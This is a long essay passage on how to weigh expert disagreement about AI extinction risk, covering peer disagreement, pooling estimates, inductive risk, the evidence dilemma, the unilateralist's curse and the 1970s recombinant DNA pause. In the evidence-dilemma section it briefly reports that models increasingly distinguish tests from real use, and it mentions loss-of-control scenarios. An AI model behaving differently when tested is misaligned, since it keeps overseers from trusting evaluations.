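Weatherson (2013) raises a different problem in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Not everyone believes the equal-weight view, and if you are 90% sure of it and meet a peer who is only 10% sure, the view itself would require you to drop to 50%.

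### Why the original evidence still counts

Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal-weight view makes the evidence itself irrelevant. Suppose two jurors study the same file, which supports a 20% chance that the accused is guilty. One juror believes 20%, but the other misreads the file and believes 80%. If both must now move to 50%, the contents of the file no longer matter. In a worse case, the file supports 30%, but one juror believes 70% and the other 90%. On the equal-weight view, once they split the difference, it is reasonable for both to believe 80%, although neither ever had a good reason to.

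Kelly proposes that people should believe what their total evidence supports, including the original evidence and their peers' judgments of it. He describes a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently rejects it. She should become less sure of the proof, even though it is correct, because she knows that she can make mistakes. A single colleague's objection wouldn't outweigh a good proof. But as more experts judge the evidence independently, their opinions count for more, until the original evidence hardly matters.

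The trouble with Kelly's view is that the juror who misread the file may feel just as confident as the one who read it correctly. Kelly says that people who reason well are "not utterly blind" to having done so, although they can't be certain of it. This is plausible for a proof, which a mathematician can recheck line by line, but less so for a forecast of human extinction.

How much experts' opinions should count depends on how good the other evidence is. There is plenty of direct evidence that criminals use AI for fraud, so an expert who denied it would be wrong no matter how many colleagues agreed. There is little direct evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction, so people have to rely more on expert opinion. But those opinions are based on the same limited evidence, so gathering more of them can't make up for the missing evidence.

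### Why AI experts are rarely peers

The two groups in Rosenberg's study were still far apart after eight weeks of argument. If the participants had accepted the equal-weight view and considered each other peers, they should have ended up much closer together. They weren't necessarily unreasonable, because AI experts seldom meet the definition of peers.

Peers in Kelly's sense have seen the same evidence and have no reason to think either is more reliable than the other. But researchers at AI companies have seen unreleased models that they can't show to anyone else. Safety researchers and superforecasters also differ in their knowledge and skills. Nobody has a record of correct forecasts about comparable catastrophes, so two AI experts can't use past results to establish that they are equally reliable, as two people who often split restaurant bills can.

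The dispute about extinction is also part of a cluster of related disagreements, like Ann and Beth's. Someone may think that language models have no goals of their own, that people can always switch a machine off, and that long theoretical arguments are usually wrong. That person will expect anyone who disagrees on all three points to be wrong about extinction too.

Experts who disagree should still take each other's views into account. Elga says that the equal-weight view requires much more deference than most people show, and it applies in full to people who share most of their outlook and differ on one point. The opinion of someone who is not a peer may also deserve some weight. If a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% thinks there is a 5% chance that a colleague's estimate of 20% is right, his own estimate should be 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 1.1%. He can stay at 0.1% only if he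 has already factored in the chance that his colleague is right.

### How an outsider can choose

An outsider isn't a peer of the experts on either side. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice, someone who has no opinions she can rely on in a field, could justifiably trust one supposed expert more than another. He listed five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

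Novices can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because many of its premises are specialist claims they can't check. They may still notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters can give those without knowing more.

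If Anyone Builds It claims this kind of advantage for people who worry about AI, saying that many eminent scientists dismiss the danger "without articulating much in the way of counterargument". That fairly describes some of LeCun's remarks. In a 2018 remark that AI Impacts collected, he said that the desire to take over the world is "correlated with testosterone" and not with intelligence, which doesn't answer Hinton's point that control is a useful subgoal. But Thorstad does answer that point, and in Rosenberg's study each side could list the other's best arguments. An outsider who judges experts by whether they answer objections can trust LeCun less for his testosterone remark, but has no such reason to distrust sceptics in general.

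Credentials don't help much. Goldman treats degrees and professional accreditation as evidence that other experts have certified a person's mastery of a field's methods and acceptance of its basic facts. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Hinton's later Nobel Prize was also for work on neural networks. No institution certifies people's ability to forecast whether an unprecedented technology will cause extinction.

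Outsiders have reason to discount what they hear from both sides, because AI companies have products to sell and many safety organisations depend on donors who fear a catastrophe. But people with a motive to make a claim may still be right.

Track records are more useful, because a claim that a novice can't check today may become easy to check later. Anyone can now see that superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad about ten years later than it did, and that Pinker underestimated language models. This is a good reason to trust what people who expected fast progress say about how capable AI will become, but a weaker reason to trust what they say about extinction.

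### When numbers count

A novice can't always assume that the side with more experts is probably right. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If she already knows the guru's opinion, she learns nothing more from hearing it from a thousand followers.

He shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose an expert, X, believes a hypothesis H. You should multiply the odds you give to H by

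P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

If another expert, Y, agrees, you should multiply the odds again, this time by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

Y's agreement with X adds no evidence if Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. The ratio of those two probabilities is then 1, even if Y doesn't always follow X.

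For example, say that X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If you start at 50% on a claim, learning that X believes it multiplies the odds by 4 and takes you to 80%. If Y is equally reliable and fully independent, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again and takes you to 94%. If Y just follows X, you stay at 80%. If Y goes through X's reasoning and agrees with 90% of X's true beliefs and 60% of the false ones, you should go up to about 86%.

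Goldman therefore asks for less than the full independence that Miller rejects. Y's agreement can add evidence even if Y learned of the claim from X, provided that Y would have had some chance of catching a mistake. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that even this weaker principle isn't true in general, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The objection deserves to be taken seriously partly because people choose whom to follow. If someone compares several experts carefully before settling on X, her choice is some evidence that X is reliable. But few followers choose that carefully, so Goldman's warning is still a good rule of thumb.

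Kelly borrows a real example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Almost all Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation accepted a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. Most of those trained at Harvard rejected it, as did Harvard's leading philosopher. A poll of both groups would mainly have shown how many students each university had.

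AI researchers also learn from teachers, colleagues and the same few famous essays, and people who sign a petition can often see who signed before them. Even slight influences like these can make a large survey much less informative, because people who share them tend to make the same errors. If the errors in any two researchers' estimates have a correlation of 0.1, the average of n estimates is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + 0.1 × (n − 1)) independent ones. For the 1,580 respondents in AI Impacts' latest survey, that is about ten independent estimates, and surveying a million people would barely increase that number. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero.

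Sceptics influence one another too. LeCun's students and admirers are no more independent of him than effective altruists are of one another. Goldman concludes that a smaller group of experts can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. For example, he wouldn't believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists outnumbered the biologists.

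### What 241 language models agree on

In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, found that language models agree closely about AI risk. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, he asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about extinction, five times at every level of reasoning each model offered. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. When AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

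This would be impressive evidence if each model were an independent expert, but Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published polls, and that the way developers train the models to behave also shapes the answers. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The answers can't simply be copied from the poll that Kauk took his question from, since its median was 5%. But 10% comes up often in writing about AI risk. It was the researchers' median when AI Impacts asked specifically about loss of control, and it is the lower end of Hinton's range.

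Some results could mean that models draw on some knowledge of their own abilities. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. When models reasoned for longer, their best estimate hardly changed, but they gave more weight to higher risks. Newer models also agreed with one another more closely. However, newer models may share more training data, and more capable models may just be better at recalling what experts have said.

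Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. That would come close to testing for the independence Goldman asks for. Until then, the 241 answers add very little to the surveys of people. Chatbot answers could even make those surveys less reliable, because a researcher who asks a chatbot about the risk before answering a survey may repeat an old poll result as a fresh opinion. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

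### Combining 20% and 0.1%

An outsider who can't choose between two experts may want to combine their estimates, which statisticians call pooling. The obvious way is to take the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. For estimates of 20% and 0.1%, roughly where Rosenberg's two groups ended up, the average is about 10%.

Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. A probability of 0.1% means odds of about 0.001. The square root of their product is about 0.0158, which is a probability of about 1.6%.

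The two rules therefore give answers that differ by a factor of more than six for the same two opinions. This problem tends not to show up in philosophers' examples, because in a case like Kelly's, where the jurors put the probability at 20% and 80%, both rules give 50%.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 0.1% | 10% | 1.6% |
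| 40% and 0.1% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 20% and 0.001% | 10% | 0.16% |
| 20% and 0% | 10% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean of a worried expert's and a sceptic's probabilities depends almost entirely on the worried expert's estimate, so it hardly matters whether the sceptic says 0.1% or 0.001%. The geometric mean gives the sceptic far more influence, and if the sceptic claims to be certain there is no risk, the result is zero.

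The arithmetic mean is the right rule if you think one of the experts is right about the world but have no idea which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.1%, which makes about 10% overall. If you trust one expert more, you can give that expert's estimate more weight.

The geometric mean makes sense if both experts are estimating the same quantity and each is off by some factor, as likely to be too high as too low. The worried expert's odds are about 250 times the sceptic's. The pooled odds are halfway between them in ratio terms, at about 16 times the sceptic's odds and one-sixteenth of the worried expert's. This rule also gives the same answer whether people pool their estimates before or after learning something new. If both experts learn of an incident that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, they double their odds,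 and the pooled odds double too. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 18.3% and updating first gives 16.8%, unless you also give more weight to the worried expert for having thought the incident more likely.

Both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean can be defended in the dispute about AI. Rosenberg's groups started from different pictures of how the world works, and one picture may be wrong, which favors the arithmetic mean. But some of the gap may come from modest differences that multiply over a long argument, which favors the geometric mean. If one person gives each of Carlsmith's six steps an 80% chance and another gives each a one-in-three chance, their final answers are 26% and 0.14%, which average about 13%. If they averaged their estimates at each step instead, they would get about 57% per step and 3.3% overall, much closer to the geometric mean of their final answers,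 which is about 1.9%.

Both rules assume that the experts have roughly the same evidence. Suppose two people start at 5%, find completely separate evidence, and each go up to 20%. Someone with both sets of evidence should be at about 54%, but any average of 20% and 20% is 20%. AI experts mostly share the same public evidence, so averaging their estimates is less misleading than in this example.

An outsider can't learn from the surveys which rule to use. If she trusts both experts equally, she can defend either 1.6% or 10%. She would struggle to defend 0.001% or 90%, because she would have to explain why she gives one expert almost no weight.

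### Is this a deep disagreement?

In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that some disputes can't be settled by argument. People in an argument usually share many beliefs and agree on what would settle the question. In what Fogelin called a deep disagreement, they don't, because their underlying principles clash. Each side can be well informed, consistent and willing to listen, and still be unmoved by the other's best arguments. Abortion was one of Fogelin's examples. Elga makes a similar point with an example of two people who disagree, Ann and Beth. Once Ann sets aside everything they disagree about, she has no common ground left for judging how reliable Beth is.

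More evidence won't necessarily resolve the dispute about AI risk, because part of the dispute is about what counts as evidence. Rosenberg's participants disagreed about how much a theoretical argument can prove, and about whether some possible events would be good or bad signs.

But the two sides share far more than Ann and Beth do. They agree that extinction would be terrible, accept ordinary scientific methods and can state their differences as probabilities. People also change their minds, as Pinker did about language models and Bengio did about takeover scenarios. The disagreement is therefore only partly deep. Tests and incidents can settle what AI systems can do, but not how far to trust arguments that go beyond the evidence.

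Even in a deep disagreement, the two sides need not be equally reasonable. Christensen points out that nobody can prove, without circular reasoning, that the past is a guide to the future. It is still more rational to believe that it is than to expect the opposite of whatever has happened before. So a person can be justified in thinking that the other side weighs the evidence badly, even without an argument that the other side would accept. An outsider has to judge which way of weighing evidence has worked better elsewhere, and both have succeeded. People who expect the world to change slowly are usually right, but physicists understood from theory that an atomic bomb was possible before anyone had built one.

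### Division as evidence

Some people treat the experts' disagreement as evidence about the danger. The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superhuman AI for many years. It argues that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine will behave. It claims that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have said that thermonuclear war posed a substantial risk of global catastrophe, while the three Turing Award winners are split two to one over AI.

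The website concedes that disagreement doesn't prove the book's thesis, and that in most fields immaturity is a sign of safety. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon, because you can't build one without understanding it. The website argues that AI is an exception because developers "grow" capable systems through training without knowing how they work inside.

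It is sound to infer from expert disagreement that the field is immature. The comparison with the Manhattan Project supports this inference poorly, because the figure is a guess and the question is about people using a weapon on purpose. AI leaders also largely agree about deliberate misuse, such as engineered pathogens. A closer parallel is the worry among some of the bomb's designers that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could check this with a calculation from physics they all accepted, but AI researchers have no such calculation for loss of control.

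Expert disagreement may be a sign that the field is immature, but it is alarming only if developers are building powerful systems they don't understand. That would be a reason to worry even if every expert agreed, so the disagreement itself adds little.

The evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is weak, but this doesn't show that the danger is small. Sceptics might argue from the disagreement among experts that it is, since strong evidence would have convinced most of them, as it convinced climate scientists of global warming. But if AI were clearly safe, someone should have been able to show that too, and nobody has convinced the people who worry.

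Disagreement among experts is weak evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, its strength depends on how much more likely experts would be to disagree if the danger were real than if it were not. In a field without an accepted theory, they would probably disagree in both cases. Suppose you put the risk at 10%, and think there would be an 80% chance of this much disagreement if the danger were real and a 60% chance if it weren't. Learning that experts disagree should then raise your estimate to about 13%. If you swap the 80% and 60%, it should fall to about 8%.

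The experts' disagreement suggests that nobody knows the answer. In a 2023 Financial Times interview quoted by AI Impacts, Bengio said, "If we disagree it means we don't know". He added that people must therefore act to protect themselves, but that doesn't follow from ignorance alone. It also depends on how bad a mistake in either direction would be.

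## Acting and speaking before there is agreement

The lack of a scientific consensus on AI risk doesn't by itself show whether governments should act now or wait. Opponents of new rules cite it when they say that governments should wait for better evidence, and supporters cite it when they say that nobody should build a machine whose dangers experts can't agree on. A government has to compare the harm of acting needlessly with the harm of waiting too long, and ask whether better evidence is likely to arrive in time.

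### How much evidence is enough

Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people, but we can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

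Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. They could use physics to estimate how unlikely this was, but not to decide how small the risk had to be before they went ahead.

Inductive risk can also make experts seem to disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is when they don't. Suppose two researchers both put the chance at 2% but differ about which mistake would be worse. One is more afraid of missing a real danger, and says the risk is serious. The other is more afraid of rules that would delay new medicines, and says nobody has established a serious risk.

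Rudner argued that scientists still make value judgments when they only report a probability and let politicians decide what to do about it. In his view, a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which again requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to find fault with his argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate. For example, an AI researcher may think that any figure between 1% and 20% is reasonable, while the minister she advises wants one number. A low number may encourage complacency and a high one may cause needless alarm, and she can't decide which to risk from the evidence alone.

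Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how philosophers tried to keep values out of the stage at which scientists justify their claims. In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, she argues that values belong at that stage, but only for deciding how much uncertainty to accept, and never as a substitute for evidence. By her standard, a researcher may say that a 5% risk is enough for her to want an international treaty, but she may not raise her estimate to 20% because she wants the treaty.

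### A threshold for action

The break-even calculation that defenders of p(doom) use works for any measure against a possible disaster. Call the cost of the measure C, the loss from the disaster L, the probability of the disaster p, and the share of the risk that the measure removes r. The measure prevents an expected loss of p × L × r, so it is worth its cost if

p > C / (L × r).

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk. The table shows its value to a sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% and to a worried expert who puts it at 20%.

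| Loss from the disaster | Threshold for acting | Expected benefit at 0.1% | Expected benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 0.05% | 2 | 400 |

If the loss is 1,000, the sceptic would reject the measure and the worried expert would accept it. An outsider who pools their estimates gets 1.6% or 10%, depending on the pooling rule, and should accept it either way. If the loss is 20,000, both the sceptic and the worried expert should accept it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 200.

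The sceptic and the worried expert agree only because the measure is cheap. If the loss is 20,000 units, the sceptic would pay up to 2 units to reduce the risk and the worried expert up to 400, so they would disagree about a measure that costs 50. This is one reason why people with very different estimates of AI risk can support the same modest rules but disagree about halting development.

### Where the rule breaks down

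Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of p(doom) also applies to the probability in this formula, and they think the other numbers are just as doubtful. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". For example, limiting who may build powerful AI could keep it away from terrorists, but it could also leave a few companies in control of it and everyone else without enough tools for defence.

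Side effects like these can reverse the answer. Suppose you think the measure that costs 1 unit, with a possible loss of 1,000, has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth. On average it then removes only 2% of the risk, and the probability of disaster needed to justify it rises from 1% to 5%. If you think the two outcomes are equally likely, no probability of disaster is high enough to justify it.

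Pascal's wager becomes a problem again when the possible loss is enormous. For a loss of a trillion units, the same measure would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 100 billion, and the chance that the measure itself causes the disaster may well be higher than that. But most of the argument about AI doesn't depend on probabilities this small. The sceptics in Rosenberg's study put the risk at 0.1%, which is still higher than governments usually tolerate from a dam or a nuclear power station.

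The formula also leaves out what people may learn by waiting. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if, like the asteroid's, it may be zero and research could show whether it is. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because no observation made today could settle whether one will happen. They do count catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

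If they are right, there is a strong case for more research, but there is a case for waiting only if that research will answer the question before the danger arrives. The astronomers had seven years and knew which observations they needed. AI researchers don't know when a dangerous system might appear, and they haven't agreed on a test that would show whether the risk is zero.

### The evidence dilemma

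Governments that act too early may lock in measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma.

Evidence about AI risk arrives slowly, partly because developers keep much of what they know about their models private. Tests before release also don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and more models can now distinguish tests from real use. The best systems improve from month to month, but a major law usually takes years. Laws that cover only models trained with a lot of computing power may also miss models improved by the newer method of letting them compute for longer when they answer.

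Several AI companies faced the dilemma in 2025, when they tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They didn't have proof of danger either, so they released the models with extra safeguards.

A government can also choose what happens by default when evidence is missing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two approaches that may ease the dilemma. In one, new evidence of risk triggers specific protective measures. In the other, developers must provide evidence of safety before they release a model. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, only the first approach lets the developer go ahead. Rudner's argument is a reason to require evidence of safety when a mistaken release would do much more harm than a mistaken delay. But Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified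 assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviour. A government that required such assurances would in effect ban the models covered by the rule.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think the dilemma is partly avoidable. They worry that politicians who demand strong evidence before passing any rule will never get it, because developers have little reason to reveal problems voluntarily. They therefore separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems (as a ban on an ingredient does for food), from process regulation, which governs how they go about it (as a requirement to print nutrition facts does). They argue that ignorance about AI risk can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to introduce process rules now. Their fifteen proposals include registration of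 the largest models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

California has since moved in roughly this direction. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which followed, discussed the evidence dilemma. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

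Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence". But the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction. The comparison does show that people can misuse demands for evidence, which is a reason to check who makes them and why.

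The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. A record like that is easy to overrate, because even if each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39%.

Casper and colleagues also understate the burden of their proposals. They call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible". That may be true of filling in a form, but independent risk assessments take time and expert staff. Even so, the burden is small compared with that of a ban, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt most claims of catastrophic risk, also support what they call "evidence-seeking policies".

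### Precaution and resilience

A precautionary policy restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage from any source and adapt to it. They don't expect experts to agree about AI risk, so they look for policies that people with opposing views can accept. They sort resilience measures into four groups and argue that three of them would help whatever AI turns out to be.

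The table compares some of these measures with restrictions on who may have powerful AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation.

| Measure | If AI is an ordinary technology | If superhuman AI could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Research on risks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Early warning systems and defences against known risks | Helps | Helps |
| Licences for developers, bans on openly released models | May make things worse by concentrating power | May help to contain it |
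| Encouraging open models and competition | Helps by spreading tools for defence | May make it harder to control |

The last row is Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group. They recommend that governments cautiously pursue these measures now and be ready to change course. Here their advice stops being neutral, because it assumes there will be time to do so. Someone who thinks a sudden loss of control is fairly likely has good reason to accept the measures in the first two rows but reject encouragement for open models.

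In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it is precautionary, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such interventions but want stronger justification for them. They also doubt that restrictions on powerful AI would achieve much, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones.

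Narayanan and Kapoor draw examples from earlier technologies. The US government once restricted encryption software because it might help criminals, but court rulings and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Programs that find security flaws automatically have been free for years, and although attackers can use them, they have become a standard tool for defenders. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, measures that would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

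These are good reasons to invest in resilience first. But the examples involve people misusing a tool, and in each case society survived the early attacks and learned from them. It is harder to see how a society could recover from an irreversible loss of control. A delay of a few months can also be valuable if defenders use the time well, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for testing models before release. They also admit that the US government has done little to improve resilience so far. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% would still put it at 18% if resilience removed a tenth of it, and would reasonably ask for further measures.

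### When one speaker is enough

An expert who warns the public or publishes a dangerous finding is also acting before there is agreement, but any expert can do this alone, whatever the others think. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and this set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

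Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Rotblat as a possible example of a general problem. Suppose that several people could each take some action, and all of them want what is best for everyone. The action would in fact do harm, but each person has some chance of misjudging it. It takes only one mistake for the action to happen. If there are N people, each with probability p of wrongly thinking the action good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

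1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five laboratories have each discovered how to remove the safeguards from a widely used AI model. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, but each laboratory independently has a 20% chance of concluding that it would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if no one is selfish or reckless, and it gets worse as more people learn the method.

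They point out that the same problem occurs in reverse when one person can block an action. Suppose that five experts will issue a warning only if all of them agree, and that each independently has an 80% chance of recognising that the warning would do good. All five will agree only 33% of the time (0.8^5), so the group will usually stay silent when it should speak.

| Rule for five people | Harmful disclosure goes out | Beneficial warning goes out |
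|---|---|---|
| Any one may speak | 67% | 99.97% |
| A majority must agree | 6% | 94% |
| All must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

Majority voting does well in the table because independent errors tend to cancel out, but AI experts' errors are unlikely to be independent. If all five experts always erred together, the harmful disclosure would go out 20% of the time under any of the three rules.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position first talk to one another, or hold a vote and respect the result. Someone who can do neither should remember that if she is the only one in favour, she has probably overestimated the benefits. The principle, which Bostrom and colleagues put as "comply in action, defy in thought", asks people to defer in what they do but lets them keep their own beliefs.

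The principle could also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support more conformity, and the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on that concession. But Bostrom and colleagues also say that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They suggest counting outsiders in the imagined vote, since many members of the public might have wanted Ellsberg to leak.

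Whether an AI researcher should worry about the unilateralist's curse depends on what she plans to reveal. Nobody can take back a method for removing safeguards or a recipe for a virus once it is published, so she should consult others first. But if she warns that AI may cause extinction, other experts can respond the next day, and so many people have already given this warning that repeating it adds little danger. For general warnings, the greater risk is probably that experts stay silent while waiting for an agreement that never comes.

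### Speaking for a divided field

An expert who decides to speak can report the range of views in the field rather than only her own, so that the audience doesn't mistake one person's opinion for a consensus. She then needs to say which experts she means, because AI Impacts' respondents and the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave very different answers. She should also avoid suggesting that the arguments for every view are equally good.

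An expert can also give her own view and label it as such. Listeners then get her reasons, which a survey result leaves out, and can hold her accountable for what she said. But they may still get a distorted picture of the field if the experts with the strongest opinions are the most willing to speak.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that scientists can take in public life in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. The pure scientist publishes findings and leaves their use to others, and the science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. The issue advocate argues for a particular policy. The honest broker sets out a range of policies and their probable effects so that others can choose. Pielke thinks the first two roles suit cases where people share the same goals and the facts are fairly certain, as when a tornado is approaching a building and everyone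 inside wants to survive. AI risk doesn't meet those conditions, which leaves the advocate and the honest broker. Pielke accepts open advocacy, but he objects to scientists who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science.

An expert can combine these approaches. She could start with the range of answers in AI Impacts' latest survey, then give her own estimate, such as 5% by 2100 if governments introduce no new rules. She could then explain the drawbacks of independent testing, licences and a pause, and say which of them she would still support if the risk were only 0.1%.

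All of this assumes openness helps the audience understand. The philosopher Stephen John argued in 2018 that it sometimes misleads people, because many have false beliefs about how science works. Someone who thinks good scientists always agree may hear an honest account of their disagreements and conclude that none of them knows anything. In 2009, for example, hackers released thousands of emails between climate scientists. Several inquiries found the scientists hadn't fabricated data, but their blunt private remarks looked suspicious to readers who expected scientists to be detached and unanimous.

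John's argument is a good reason not to assume that more disclosure always leads to truer beliefs, but a much weaker reason to hide a disagreement. Geneticists had a similar reason for hiding their differences over radiation in 1956. People who discover that experts misled them may stop trusting those experts about anything. It seems better to report the disagreement and explain why experts in a young field often disagree, though only experiments with real audiences can show whether that works.

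### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins or insert DNA from tumour viruses. They acknowledged that they were judging a potential risk and had few data.

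Researchers kept to the pause until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could continue. They agreed on guidelines under which experiments judged riskier would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. Bostrom and colleagues give the pause as an example of how a group can avoid the unilateralist's curse, because scientists waited to decide together instead of each relying on their own judgment.

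Recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than scientists had feared. In the late 1970s researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The US National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules at about the same time. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists had since done countless experiments with recombinant DNA and that, as far as anyone knew, none had harmed public health.

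This doesn't show that the scientists were wrong to speak. They had to decide on the evidence available in 1974, and under the threshold rule even a small chance of a cancer epidemic could justify delaying a few kinds of experiment for seven months. The pause was also easy to reverse. But the warning had other drawbacks. The rules that followed slowed some research for years, and in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months.

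The case is encouraging for people who want to warn about AI early, but the biologists had large advantages. They could name the experiments that worried them and describe how each might cause harm. They could also test their fears on mice within a few years, with little risk to the public. Most importantly, only a few laboratories could do the work in 1974. Nearly all were academic, and several of the letter's signers ran one of them.

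## Whether AI developers should start or join the public conversation

The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 were mostly academics with nothing to sell, whereas the people who know most about the newest AI systems work for companies that sell them. These people can tell outsiders things that nobody else knows, but outsiders also have more reason to distrust their warnings.

An AI developer joins a public conversation when it answers questions other people have raised or supplies evidence they have asked for. It starts one when it chooses the subject, how to frame it and when to raise it. Starting a conversation gives the developer more influence over what people discuss, and therefore needs more justification.

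It also matters whether a company or one of its employees is speaking. A company can publish its own test results and promise to act on them, though lawyers and press officers usually check the wording. Employees can be much blunter but usually can't share the confidential data behind their opinions.

### What insiders said in September 2026

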